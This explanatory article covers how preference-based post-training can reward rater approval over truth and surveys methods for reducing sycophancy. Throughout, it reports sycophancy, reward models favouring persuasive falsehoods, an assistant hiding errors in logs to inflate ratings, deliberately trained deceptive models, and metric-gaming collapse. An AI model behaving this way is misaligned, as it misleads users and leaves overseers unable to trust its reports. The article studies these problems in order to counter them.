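# Training language models to report the truth rather than what raters approve

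## How rater approval and truth come apart

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In much of post-training, a person or another model scores an answer or compares it with another, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more common. The judge often has no way to check the facts, so they may prefer a false answer because it is fluent or repeats what they already believed. Training then makes that kind of answer more common too.

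### The training loop

Much of the vocabulary comes from a three-step recipe that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022 and that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats as canonical. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the network to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers until it replies to questions instead of continuing the text. In the second, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and raters mark the ones they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices so that it can score answers no rater has seen. In the third, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though AI judges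 now supply some of the feedback. Rater approval means the score or preference that a human or AI judge gives an answer, whether or not the answer is true.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in scores into a probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

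Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the raters' choice, over all the pairs, which pushes up the score of whichever answer they chose. Reinforcement learning then maximises the expected score minus a penalty equal to β times the distance between the model's current distribution of answers and the one it started with. A large β keeps the model near its starting point. None of these expressions includes a term for truth, so if raters choose a false answer over a true one, training raises its score just as it would raise a true answer's.

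Other methods change parts of this loop. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It adjusts the model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen copy of the starting model does. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result sets the direction and size of the update. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each.

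GRPO works with rewards from any source, including a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented post-training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, such as one that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. RLVR has not replaced training on rater approval. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe used about a million preference pairs before a short RLVR stage on some 10,000 prompts, and DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, finished with a stage that mixed checked rewards with preference reward models. Mixing them makes sense because no program can check which of two poems is better. But assistants often answer checkable questions and questions of taste in the same reply, and a rater's single preference covers the style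 and the facts together.

### Accuracy, truthful reporting and approval

Accuracy, truthful reporting and approval are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often a model's stated answers match the facts. Truthful reporting means stating the answer that the model's own information best supports, even when a rater or user would prefer another. Approval is the judge's verdict on the answer. Each can fail while the other two hold, as an invented example can show.

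California produces more peaches than any other US state, though many people would say Georgia does. Suppose a model's information points to California and it answers California, but a rater who is sure of Georgia marks the answer down. The answer is accurate, and it is truthful because it matches the model's information, but the rater doesn't approve it. Now suppose the model's training text mentioned Georgia peaches so often that its information points to Georgia. It answers Georgia, and the same rater approves. This answer is also truthful, but it is wrong. Finally, suppose a user tells this misinformed model that the answer must be California. The model switches to California, and the user approves. The answer is now accurate, but the model has repeated the user's opinion instead of reporting what its own information supported.

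That last failure is sycophancy, which means changing an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want, without new evidence. Switching would have been reasonable if the user had cited crop statistics, because those are evidence. Some definitions are narrower. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only agreement with a false stance, so they would not count the switch to California, which happened to be correct.

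Real models can also be accurate without reporting truthfully. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models factual questions in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then raised the same point in a prompt that gave the model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement. Their accuracy score compares the belief with the facts, a slightly different sense of "accuracy" from the one above, and their honesty score compares the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the pressure came from a task rather than a user's opinion. The "belief" is also only an output, collected without that pressure. Still, the result rules out using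 accuracy as a measure of truthful reporting.

### One hundred answers

Rater approval can rise without accuracy improving, and a developer who tracks only approval would mistake this for progress. In this invented example, a model gives 100 answers before training for approval and 100 after, and 60 are right each time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 60) | 54 | 56 |
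| Wrong answers approved (of 40) | 12 | 28 |
| Approval | 66% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| MCC | about 0.62 | about 0.31 |

The last row is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the raters' verdicts match the truth. Its numerator is the number of right answers approved times the number of wrong answers rejected, minus the number of wrong answers approved times the number of right answers rejected. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the approved, rejected, right and wrong totals. The MCC is (54 × 28 − 12 × 6) / √(66 × 34 × 60 × 40), or about 0.62, before training and (56 × 12 − 28 × 4) / √(84 × 16 × 60 × 40), or about 0.31, afterwards.

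Approval rose by 18 points, and 16 of the 18 extra approvals went to wrong answers. A user who relies on the raters' approval is worse off, because a third of the approved answers are now false, up from 18%. The model has learned to win the raters' approval without learning anything about the questions. These numbers are made up, but in an RLHF experiment with human evaluators, approval rose in this way while the evaluators became worse at catching errors.

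### What raters choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of how much actual raters favour agreement over truth. The study began with five assistants from 2023. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the assistants frequently repeated the error, although each had named the right poet when the researchers asked directly who wrote the poem.

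To see whether preference data could be a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs, and a logistic regression predicted the crowd-workers' choices from those features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out pairs correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance, but GPT-4 judged which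 reply was more truthful without a separate fact-check.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested agreement against truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and prepared three replies to a user who held each one. The first was a bare correction ("I don't think that's right"), the second a paragraph explaining the error, and the third a persuasive paragraph agreeing with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who compared the falsehood with the explained correction tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions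 got harder.

The 95% figure is less damning than it looks, because it comes from comparing a one-line rebuff with a polished paragraph, and a judge might reasonably want an explanation. The 45% figure is more telling, but it also describes something close to a worst case. The researchers instructed a model to deceive subtly and kept the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the truthful paragraph had no such selection. In the human experiment, according to the appendix to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, five crowd-workers judged each pair, for 1,330 judgments in all. They were told not to look anything up, and they were not the people who held the misconception. The experiment therefore tests whether an outsider without references can tell a sound argument from a plausible one, and gives little evidence about how people respond to flattery of their own views.

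In another experiment, a model wrote 4,096 sycophantically inclined replies to each misconception, and different judges picked the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge, which picks a truthful reply whenever one exists, picked a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available. Across all the misconceptions, selection by the reward model did reduce sycophancy, but by less than selection by a better judge would have. Sycophancy was also already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and SFT contribute to it too.

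In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether people prefer replies that agree with the user even when they should not. They graded replies in three preference datasets for agreement and sorted the users' claims by validity. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The difference was +10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, +8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and +1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims, where agreeing is correct. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF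 and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

This weakens the popular claim that raters simply like agreement. Preference data could still be at fault, because a model trained on many examples in which the user is right may learn that agreement is rewarded and go on agreeing with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, since they audited the labels without training a model on them.

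### Where training can change

Developers can intervene at four places in the loop. They can change the examples so that a user's stated opinion doesn't predict the right answer and agreeing with it earns nothing on average. They can change the label, replacing the rater's impression with a verified label, which is a correct answer established by a reference, a test or a proof checker. In the example of the hundred answers, the 28 wrong answers that won approval would then earn nothing. Shapira and colleagues attribute a bias towards agreement to a faulty specification when the reward is checked, and to statistical patterns in the raters' judgements when it is learned. However, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists less frequent abstention and poorer calibration among the side effects of training with checked rewards, and a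 model that guesses when it should admit ignorance is not reporting truthfully.

Another option is to improve the judging. Human raters may do better with subject expertise, or after a debate between two models. The instructions given to AI judges can also favour agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, and the rubric for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with GRPO against such rubrics. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% under rubrics that stressed 20 of these values and 36.9% under rubrics that stressed the opposites. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked the values because they expected an effect. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

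Finally, a developer can keep the judge but change the reward formula to subtract a penalty, for instance when an answer persuades the judge of something false.

The first question about any of these changes is whether it restores truthful reporting, and measuring accuracy alone isn't enough to tell. Suppose the model in the invented example had information supporting the right answer to 15 of the 40 questions it got wrong. Restoring truthful reporting on those 15 would raise accuracy from 60% to 75% without teaching the model any new facts. Teaching it 15 new facts could also raise accuracy to 75%, but leave its habit of pleasing raters intact. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter has to compare the model's answers with and without pressure.

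A network's internal activations may carry a signal for whether a statement is true. Training could change that signal, or it could change only what the model says. Lambert describes a view of post-training as elicitation, in which training mostly draws out what the base model already contains. Lambert expects this view to hold better for light training than for the heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. On this view, a modest intervention against sycophancy would mainly change what the model says. The answers might look identical whether or not the signal changed, until a user applies a kind of pressure that the training never covered.

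## Theory: which rewards make a true report the best-paid one

For some rewards, researchers can work out mathematically which answers score highest before training a model. The results below cover learned rewards that favour agreement, raters who see only part of what a model did, and rewards that compare a model's answers with one another instead of with an answer key.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

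Shapira and colleagues start from a known solution to the RLHF objective. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each answer would be

new probability = base probability × e^(t·r) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimization pressure, t, is 1/β, so a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model means more pressure.

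Now take a prompt in which the user states something false, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the base model's chance of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of e^(t·r) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over its corrections. Then

change in the chance of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Training therefore amplifies agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model almost always corrects the user, so training does little to amplify agreement in a model that is sure of its answer.

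Under weak pressure, the condition depends mainly on whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh the average. As an invented example, suppose the base model agrees 30% of the time and every correction gets a reward of 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers get −1, and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, gets 3. Agreeing answers then average −0.6, less than a correction, and training at t = 0.1 lowers agreement slightly, to 29%. At t = 1, m₁ is 2.34 and m₀ is 1, so agreement rises to 50%, even though a developer who compared only average rewards would have judged this reward safe.

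Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction and average them over all such pairs. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. Agreeing answers can win most pairs and still get the lower average reward. If raters choose them 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.09, and corrections get slightly more reward on average. So an audit that only counts how often the more agreeable reply wins, like the one by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, can't determine which kind of answer the reward will favor.

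To find out how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled answers from a different model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, since the gap predicted how selection would change another model's answers.

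### The agreement penalty

The remedy that follows from this analysis is to subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

λ = max(0, (1/t) · ln(m₁/m₀))

In the example, λ is ln 2.34, or 0.85. Subtracting it divides the weight of every agreeing answer by 2.34, which brings agreement back from 50% to 30%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree with the false claim no more often than the base model does, the penalty produces the single one closest to the uncorrected RLHF model. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. The constraint applies only to the total probability of agreeing, so the smallest change that meets it scales the probabilities of all the agreeing answers down by one factor and those of all the corrections up by another. The proportions within each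 group stay as RLHF set them.

Keeping those proportions preserves what the model learned from RLHF about tone and format, but it also preserves the shift toward persuasive answers. In the example, persuasive answers make up 86% of the corrected model's agreeing answers, up from 10% of the base model's. The corrected model still endorses the false claim 30% of the time, as often as the base model did, and does so more convincingly. The penalty stops RLHF from making sycophancy more frequent, but it doesn't add truthful reporting that the base model lacked.

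Applying it also requires knowing which prompts contain a false claim and detecting when an answer agrees with that claim. Agreement is often implicit, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Calculating λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ that limits agreement on average. They did not train a model with either version. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to choose among sampled answers.

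### Raters who see only part of what happened

Someone must know that a claim is false before it can be penalised. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters lack that information. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads only the log. If an installation fails, the assistant can suppress the error message so that the log looks clean.

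The assistant's actions, taken together, have a true value. The rater sees some of the actions, forms a belief about the rest, and rates according to the value they expect under that belief. J is a model's average true value, and J_obs is its average value as the rater estimates it. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF trains the model to maximise J_obs.

The rater can err in two directions. The overestimation error is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error is the reverse. Call their averages E⁺ and E⁻. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, each relative to a reference model:

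- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher. The model looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻ is lower and J is lower. The model corrects the rater's underestimate but does worse work overall.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week, leaving no time to plan the coming week.

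Suppose one model is the best by the raters' estimates but not in truth, and another is the best in truth but not by the estimates. Lang and colleagues prove that the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The proof is short. For any model,

E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

because both sides measure the average amount by which the rater's estimate is too high. The top-rated model has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so the right-hand side is larger for it, and the left-hand side must be larger too. That requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ alongside its higher rating is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ alongside its lower true value is overjustification. For instance, if the truly best model does work worth 6 that the rater puts at 5, and the top-rated model does work worth 4 that the rater puts at 7, then E⁺ rises from 0 to 3, E⁻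 falls from 1 to 0, and both failures occur.

This result doesn't mean that RLHF must produce lies, because a model can overjustify without saying anything false. Which failure earns more reward depends on how suspicious the rater is. A rater who assumes a clean log means nothing went wrong rewards an assistant for hiding errors. A rater who distrusts a sparse log may reward an assistant for filling it with unwanted detail to prove that an installation succeeded.

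The theorem assumes that the same events always give the rater the same view, and that the rater's choices follow a Bradley-Terry formula applied to expected value. Its most important assumption is that the rater's beliefs don't adjust to the model being rated. If the rater knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear, but real raters are far from this. The result also covers DPO, which learns from the same choices.

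Careful voting can't always make up for missing information. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which a good outcome and a mediocre one look identical to the rater. The best action usually leads to the good outcome but occasionally to a visible failure, while a safer action always leads to the mediocre one. No pattern of votes makes training prefer the best action. They also tried giving the learning algorithm an exact description of what the rater believes. In four toy settings where standard RLHF failed, this version found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices provided no information for distinguishing two outcomes that looked the same.

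### The Bayesian Truth Serum

When raters can't check an answer, a developer can instead score a model's answers against one another. Rewarding the majority answer is risky, because most of the answers may have gone along with the user. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec devised for surveys in 2004, asks each respondent to give an answer and predict how the others will answer. An answer scores higher the more its actual share exceeds its predicted share.

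Honest answers should earn a higher reward because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who believes "true" expects that answer to be more common than someone who believes "false" does. The group's prediction falls between the two, so each respondent can expect their own honest answer to be more common than the group predicted.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, turned this score into a reward for GRPO. They sample 64 responses to one prompt, each with an answer and a predicted percentage, and treat the responses as survey respondents. The reward adds two parts:

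information score = ln(actual share of the answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares)

prediction score = sum over the possible answers of actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share)

Suppose 6 of 8 sampled answers are "true", and every response predicts that 60% will be. A "true" answer gets an information score of ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22, and a "false" answer gets ln(0.25/0.40) = −0.47. All eight responses made the same prediction, so they all get the same prediction score, about −0.05. The totals are 0.17 and −0.52, and they sum to zero across the group. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, giving +0.58 and −1.73. It would give the same two numbers if every response had predicted 74%, so a small gap between the predicted and actual shares can change the model as much as a large one.

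The score depends as much on the predictions as on the answers. If all eight responses had predicted 80%, "true" would earn an information score of −0.06 and "false" +0.22, so training would favour "false" instead. If the predictions were 60% and some of the six had answered "true" merely to agree with the user, the score would reward them for it. The score penalises flattery on average only once the predictions account for how many other responses are flattering the user.

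The proofs depend on three assumptions. First, each sampled response has a private signal, drawn independently from the belief the model acquired in training, and all responses have the same prior expectations. Second, each signal is informative about the others. Third, a sycophantic response repeats the user's view regardless of its signal, so the user's opinion affects only the final answer. Under these assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that the best prediction is an accurate one. They also prove that, in a large enough group, an honest answer receives a higher reward on average than one that copies the user, even when some of the other responses are sycophantic.

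"On average" here means across questions, so honest answering can still earn less on a particular question. If the model already gives the user's view a 90% probability while the predictions are near 50%, always repeating the user earns about 0.59 and honest answering about 0.37. This exception is fairly harmless, since the model mostly believes the user. If the model gives the user's view only a 10% probability, repeating it earns −1.61.

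A group also can't raise its information score by settling on another shared rule for answering. However, if every response states the opposite of its belief, the group scores as well as an honest group. The researchers rely on the starting model being mostly honest to keep training from reaching that outcome. If all responses give the user's answer and predict it with certainty, each earns zero and GRPO makes no change, so a model that reaches complete agreement stays there.

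### Testing the score on small models

Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 true/false questions that each came with a user's opinion. In one, the user claims to live in Yangon and says that it is the capital of Myanmar. On 100 held-out questions, adding the opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two points. New knowledge should have raised both figures, so training seems to have recovered truthful reporting. The result comes from a single training run, though, and supervised training on labelled synthetic data did slightly better with about an eightieth of the compute.

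The effect did not carry over well to other models. With the ordinary prompt, which asks only for an answer, the flip rate rose by one to three points on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Some of these models had less room to improve. Qwen3, for example, changed only 10% of its answers to begin with. The flip rate fell by nine points on Phi-3-mini, but the researchers had chosen that checkpoint by hand, using the correct answers, after further training made the model give the same answer every time. In longer conversations with repeated pushback, all five models held their position for more turns on average, and three of the gains were statistically significant.

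The researchers also trained SmolLM3 on separate parts of the reward. With the information score alone, the model collapsed onto one answer and its accuracy fell to about 50%. This is expected from the theory, because nothing then keeps the predictions accurate. With the prediction score alone, flips fell by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward and 18 for a reward based on the correct answer. This drop is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which honest and sycophantic answers earn the same prediction score on average.

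Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested explanations. First, the model reads in its prompt that surprisingly common answers earn a reward, which could by itself discourage agreement. Second, responses that give the majority answer may make better predictions. A third possible explanation is the prompt's wording. The model has to estimate what percentage of "people on Earth" would say "true", but the reward compares that estimate with the model's own sampled answers. Early in training, this favours answers that the model gives more often than it predicts people would, which may be the correct ones on questions about popular myths.

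A comparison with three related scoring rules casts further doubt on the original explanation. Robust BTS changes the formula so that honesty is an equilibrium even in small groups, where no respondent gains by being the only one to lie. Its randomized version also keeps the group's total payment constant. The Peer Truth Serum uses no predictions. It pays respondents for matching another response, and pays more when the shared answer has been rare in the past. The last column gives the change in flips under the ordinary prompt.

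| Scoring rule | When honesty is an equilibrium | Pays more for rarer answers | Change in flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | In large groups | Yes | −19 points |
| Robust BTS | In groups of three or more | No | +11 points |
| Randomized Robust BTS | In groups of three or more | No | About 0 |
| Peer Truth Serum | Under a condition on beliefs that the researchers did not check | Yes | −15 points |

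The rules with the stronger guarantees did worse. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the bonus for rarer answers explains the difference. But the two Robust rules score each response against only one or two others, which makes their rewards much noisier. That noise could also explain the difference, and four runs on one dataset aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

### Peer prediction with a weak expert

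The Bayesian Truth Serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction. Another member suits long written answers, where counting identical responses is impossible. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a third model, the expert, predict what another participant wrote:

score = ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

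If the expert gives the other answer a probability of 20% before reading this answer and 50% after, the score is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If reading it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is −0.69. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium when all the models have the same prior expectations, and that no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. When the priors differ, the result holds approximately for a large pool of participants and experts whose priors come from the same population.

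In the training experiment, they first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, preferring the answer in each pair that a single 135-million-parameter expert scored higher. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's direct ratings did. In separate detection tests, such judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with experts more than 100 times smaller than the participants.

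The recovery is impressive for such a small expert, but it undid a deception that the researchers had deliberately trained into the model. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The answers also came from a pool with three honest participants for each deceptive one. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert was less prone to this. The theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, but copies of one model facing the same user are likely to be sycophantic together.

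The scores also track accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The negative correlation in general knowledge is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use the method against popular misconceptions.

### From a reward to a trained network

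Training makes some of a language model's sampled answers more likely and others less so. The answers don't weigh up payments as survey respondents might, so the talk of strategy only describes where training might settle. That description could still be useful if its assumptions roughly hold. The most doubtful assumption is that the user's opinion affects only the final answer. Mytsyk and colleagues support it with transcripts in which the model reaches one conclusion in its reasoning and then outputs the opposite. But they also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that sycophancy involves changes deeper in the network. If the user's opinion has already altered the reasoning, the "private signal" is itself sycophantic, and a response that reports it faithfully will still count as honest.

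Even a perfect reward of this kind would be highest when the model reports its own belief, which may be false. The misinformed model in the peach example would get a higher reward for answering "Georgia" than "California", so it would keep making the error. A reward based on the correct answer would fix the error, but it can also teach a model to bluff if the penalty for wrong guesses is too small.

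Training also may not produce the answer that gets the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues describe the exact optimum of an idealised objective, and Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers get a higher reward on average, but say they have not proved that GRPO will make the model less sycophantic. In two of their runs, the model learned to give the same answer to everything, which brought its flip rate close to zero without making it honest.

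All of these rewards depend only on a model's outputs, so we can't use a proof about them to tell whether training changed the network's internal representations or only its outputs.

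## Training on data where the user's opinion says nothing about the answer

A developer can also keep the same reward and change the training examples so that the users in them are right no more often than chance. This takes little compute.

### The original recipe

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) developed the method on Flan-PaLM, a set of Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters. They started with 17 public datasets that already had labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and turned each item into a claim. For example, "'This movie is great' is positive sentiment" is a true claim, and changing "is" to "is not" before "positive sentiment" makes it false. A template then adds an invented user, with a random name, age and university, who agrees or disagrees with the claim at random. The model must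 choose "Agree" or "Disagree", and the target answer depends only on whether the claim is true.

| Claim | User | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Disagrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Agrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Disagrees | Disagree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Agrees | Disagree |

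The first row is one of the researchers' own examples, in which the user is a 69-year-old professor at Stanford. The user is right in two of the four rows, so the user's opinion doesn't help predict the target.

Suppose a model's own information gives the right answer for 70% of claims, and users in its earlier training data were right 80% of the time, so agreeing with the user was the better rule. In new data where the user's opinion is unrelated to the answer, agreeing is right only half the time, so training favours using the model's own information.

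For the other 30% of claims, neither the user's opinion nor the model's information predicts the target, so the model can only guess, and it may learn to guess whenever a user states a view. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on 100,000 claims without opinions and removed every claim it got wrong from its training set. The 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training on unfiltered data but almost perfectly after training on filtered data.

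The filter doesn't help when a model answers mostly at random. If a model can reliably classify 40 of 100 claims and answers the other 60 at random, it will get about 30 of those right by chance. The filter then keeps about 70 claims, including the 30 or so that the model got right only by chance. Wei and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with their smallest model.

The researchers fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on a mix of five parts generated data to one part ordinary instruction data. They then tested it on 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, with and without an endorsement from a self-described mathematics professor. Before training, the three larger models rejected nearly all the sums when there was no endorsement but tended to accept them when the professor endorsed them. After training, these models rejected nearly all the sums in both cases, but the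 8-billion-parameter model began agreeing with every one.

The models also became less likely to match a user's views on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that had no correct answer. The reduction was 8.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 4.7% for one 62-billion-parameter model, 10.0% for another, and between 4.7% and 8.8% for the largest model. The training data contained only claims with correct answers, so the effect transferred to a different kind of question. It was smaller on questions whose wording differed more from the training template, and training beyond 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again.

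The result on sums is weaker than it looks because all the sums were false, so a model that had learned to reject every claim would also have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models couldn't reliably recognise them as true even before a user gave an opinion.

### Tuning a few attention heads

Fine-tuning a whole network to resist users can damage its other abilities. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by training only the parts most responsible for sycophancy. They studied what happens when a user responds to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B Chat wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions, and on 81.11% it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

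The researchers looked for the cause among the attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on two almost identical follow-ups, one where the user doubts the answer and one where the user believes it. They replaced a single head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measured how much this reduced the model's tendency to begin with "Apologies" instead of "Yes". Only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. Disabling those heads one after another cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%.

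Chen and colleagues' method, supervised pinpoint tuning, fine-tunes these heads and freezes the rest of the model. They report that it reduced sycophancy at least as well as ordinary SFT, with little loss in reasoning, arithmetic or coding.

### Preference pairs and consistency training

The model can also supply its own training targets. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question twice, once plainly and once with a user suggesting a wrong answer. For DPO, they marked the reply to the plain question as preferred and the reply to the other version as rejected. This worked very well on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of their five models, but was the least effective method on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

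Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, uses only the preferred reply:

loss = −ln P(model's reply to the plain question | question with the user's opinion)

The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the misinformed model in the peach example would learn to keep answering "Georgia" whatever the user said. BCT therefore aims directly at truthful reporting, and it can use questions that Wei and colleagues' filter would remove.

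On the sycophancy tests, BCT made all five models less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer without lowering their accuracy on plain questions. Irpan and colleagues also trained the models on replies that the older GPT-3.5 had written. This did worse than BCT on every model, except that the two methods tied on sycophancy for the smallest model, which suggests that freshly generated targets help.

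A variant called activation consistency training (ACT) trains the network's internal activations, rather than its words, to match across the two versions of the question. It penalises the squared distance between the activations over the text that both versions share at the end. Before any training, the researchers copied the activations from the plain question into Gemma 2 2B as it read the version with the opinion. The model then avoided the user's answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. After training with ACT, it did so 64% of the time.

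ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally, but they changed the network in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the replies to prompts with and without the user's opinion more alike, even though it pushed the activations on those prompts further apart.

Consistency training also preserves whatever the model does on the plain question, good or bad. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training worsened existing misalignment.

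### A comparison on one small model

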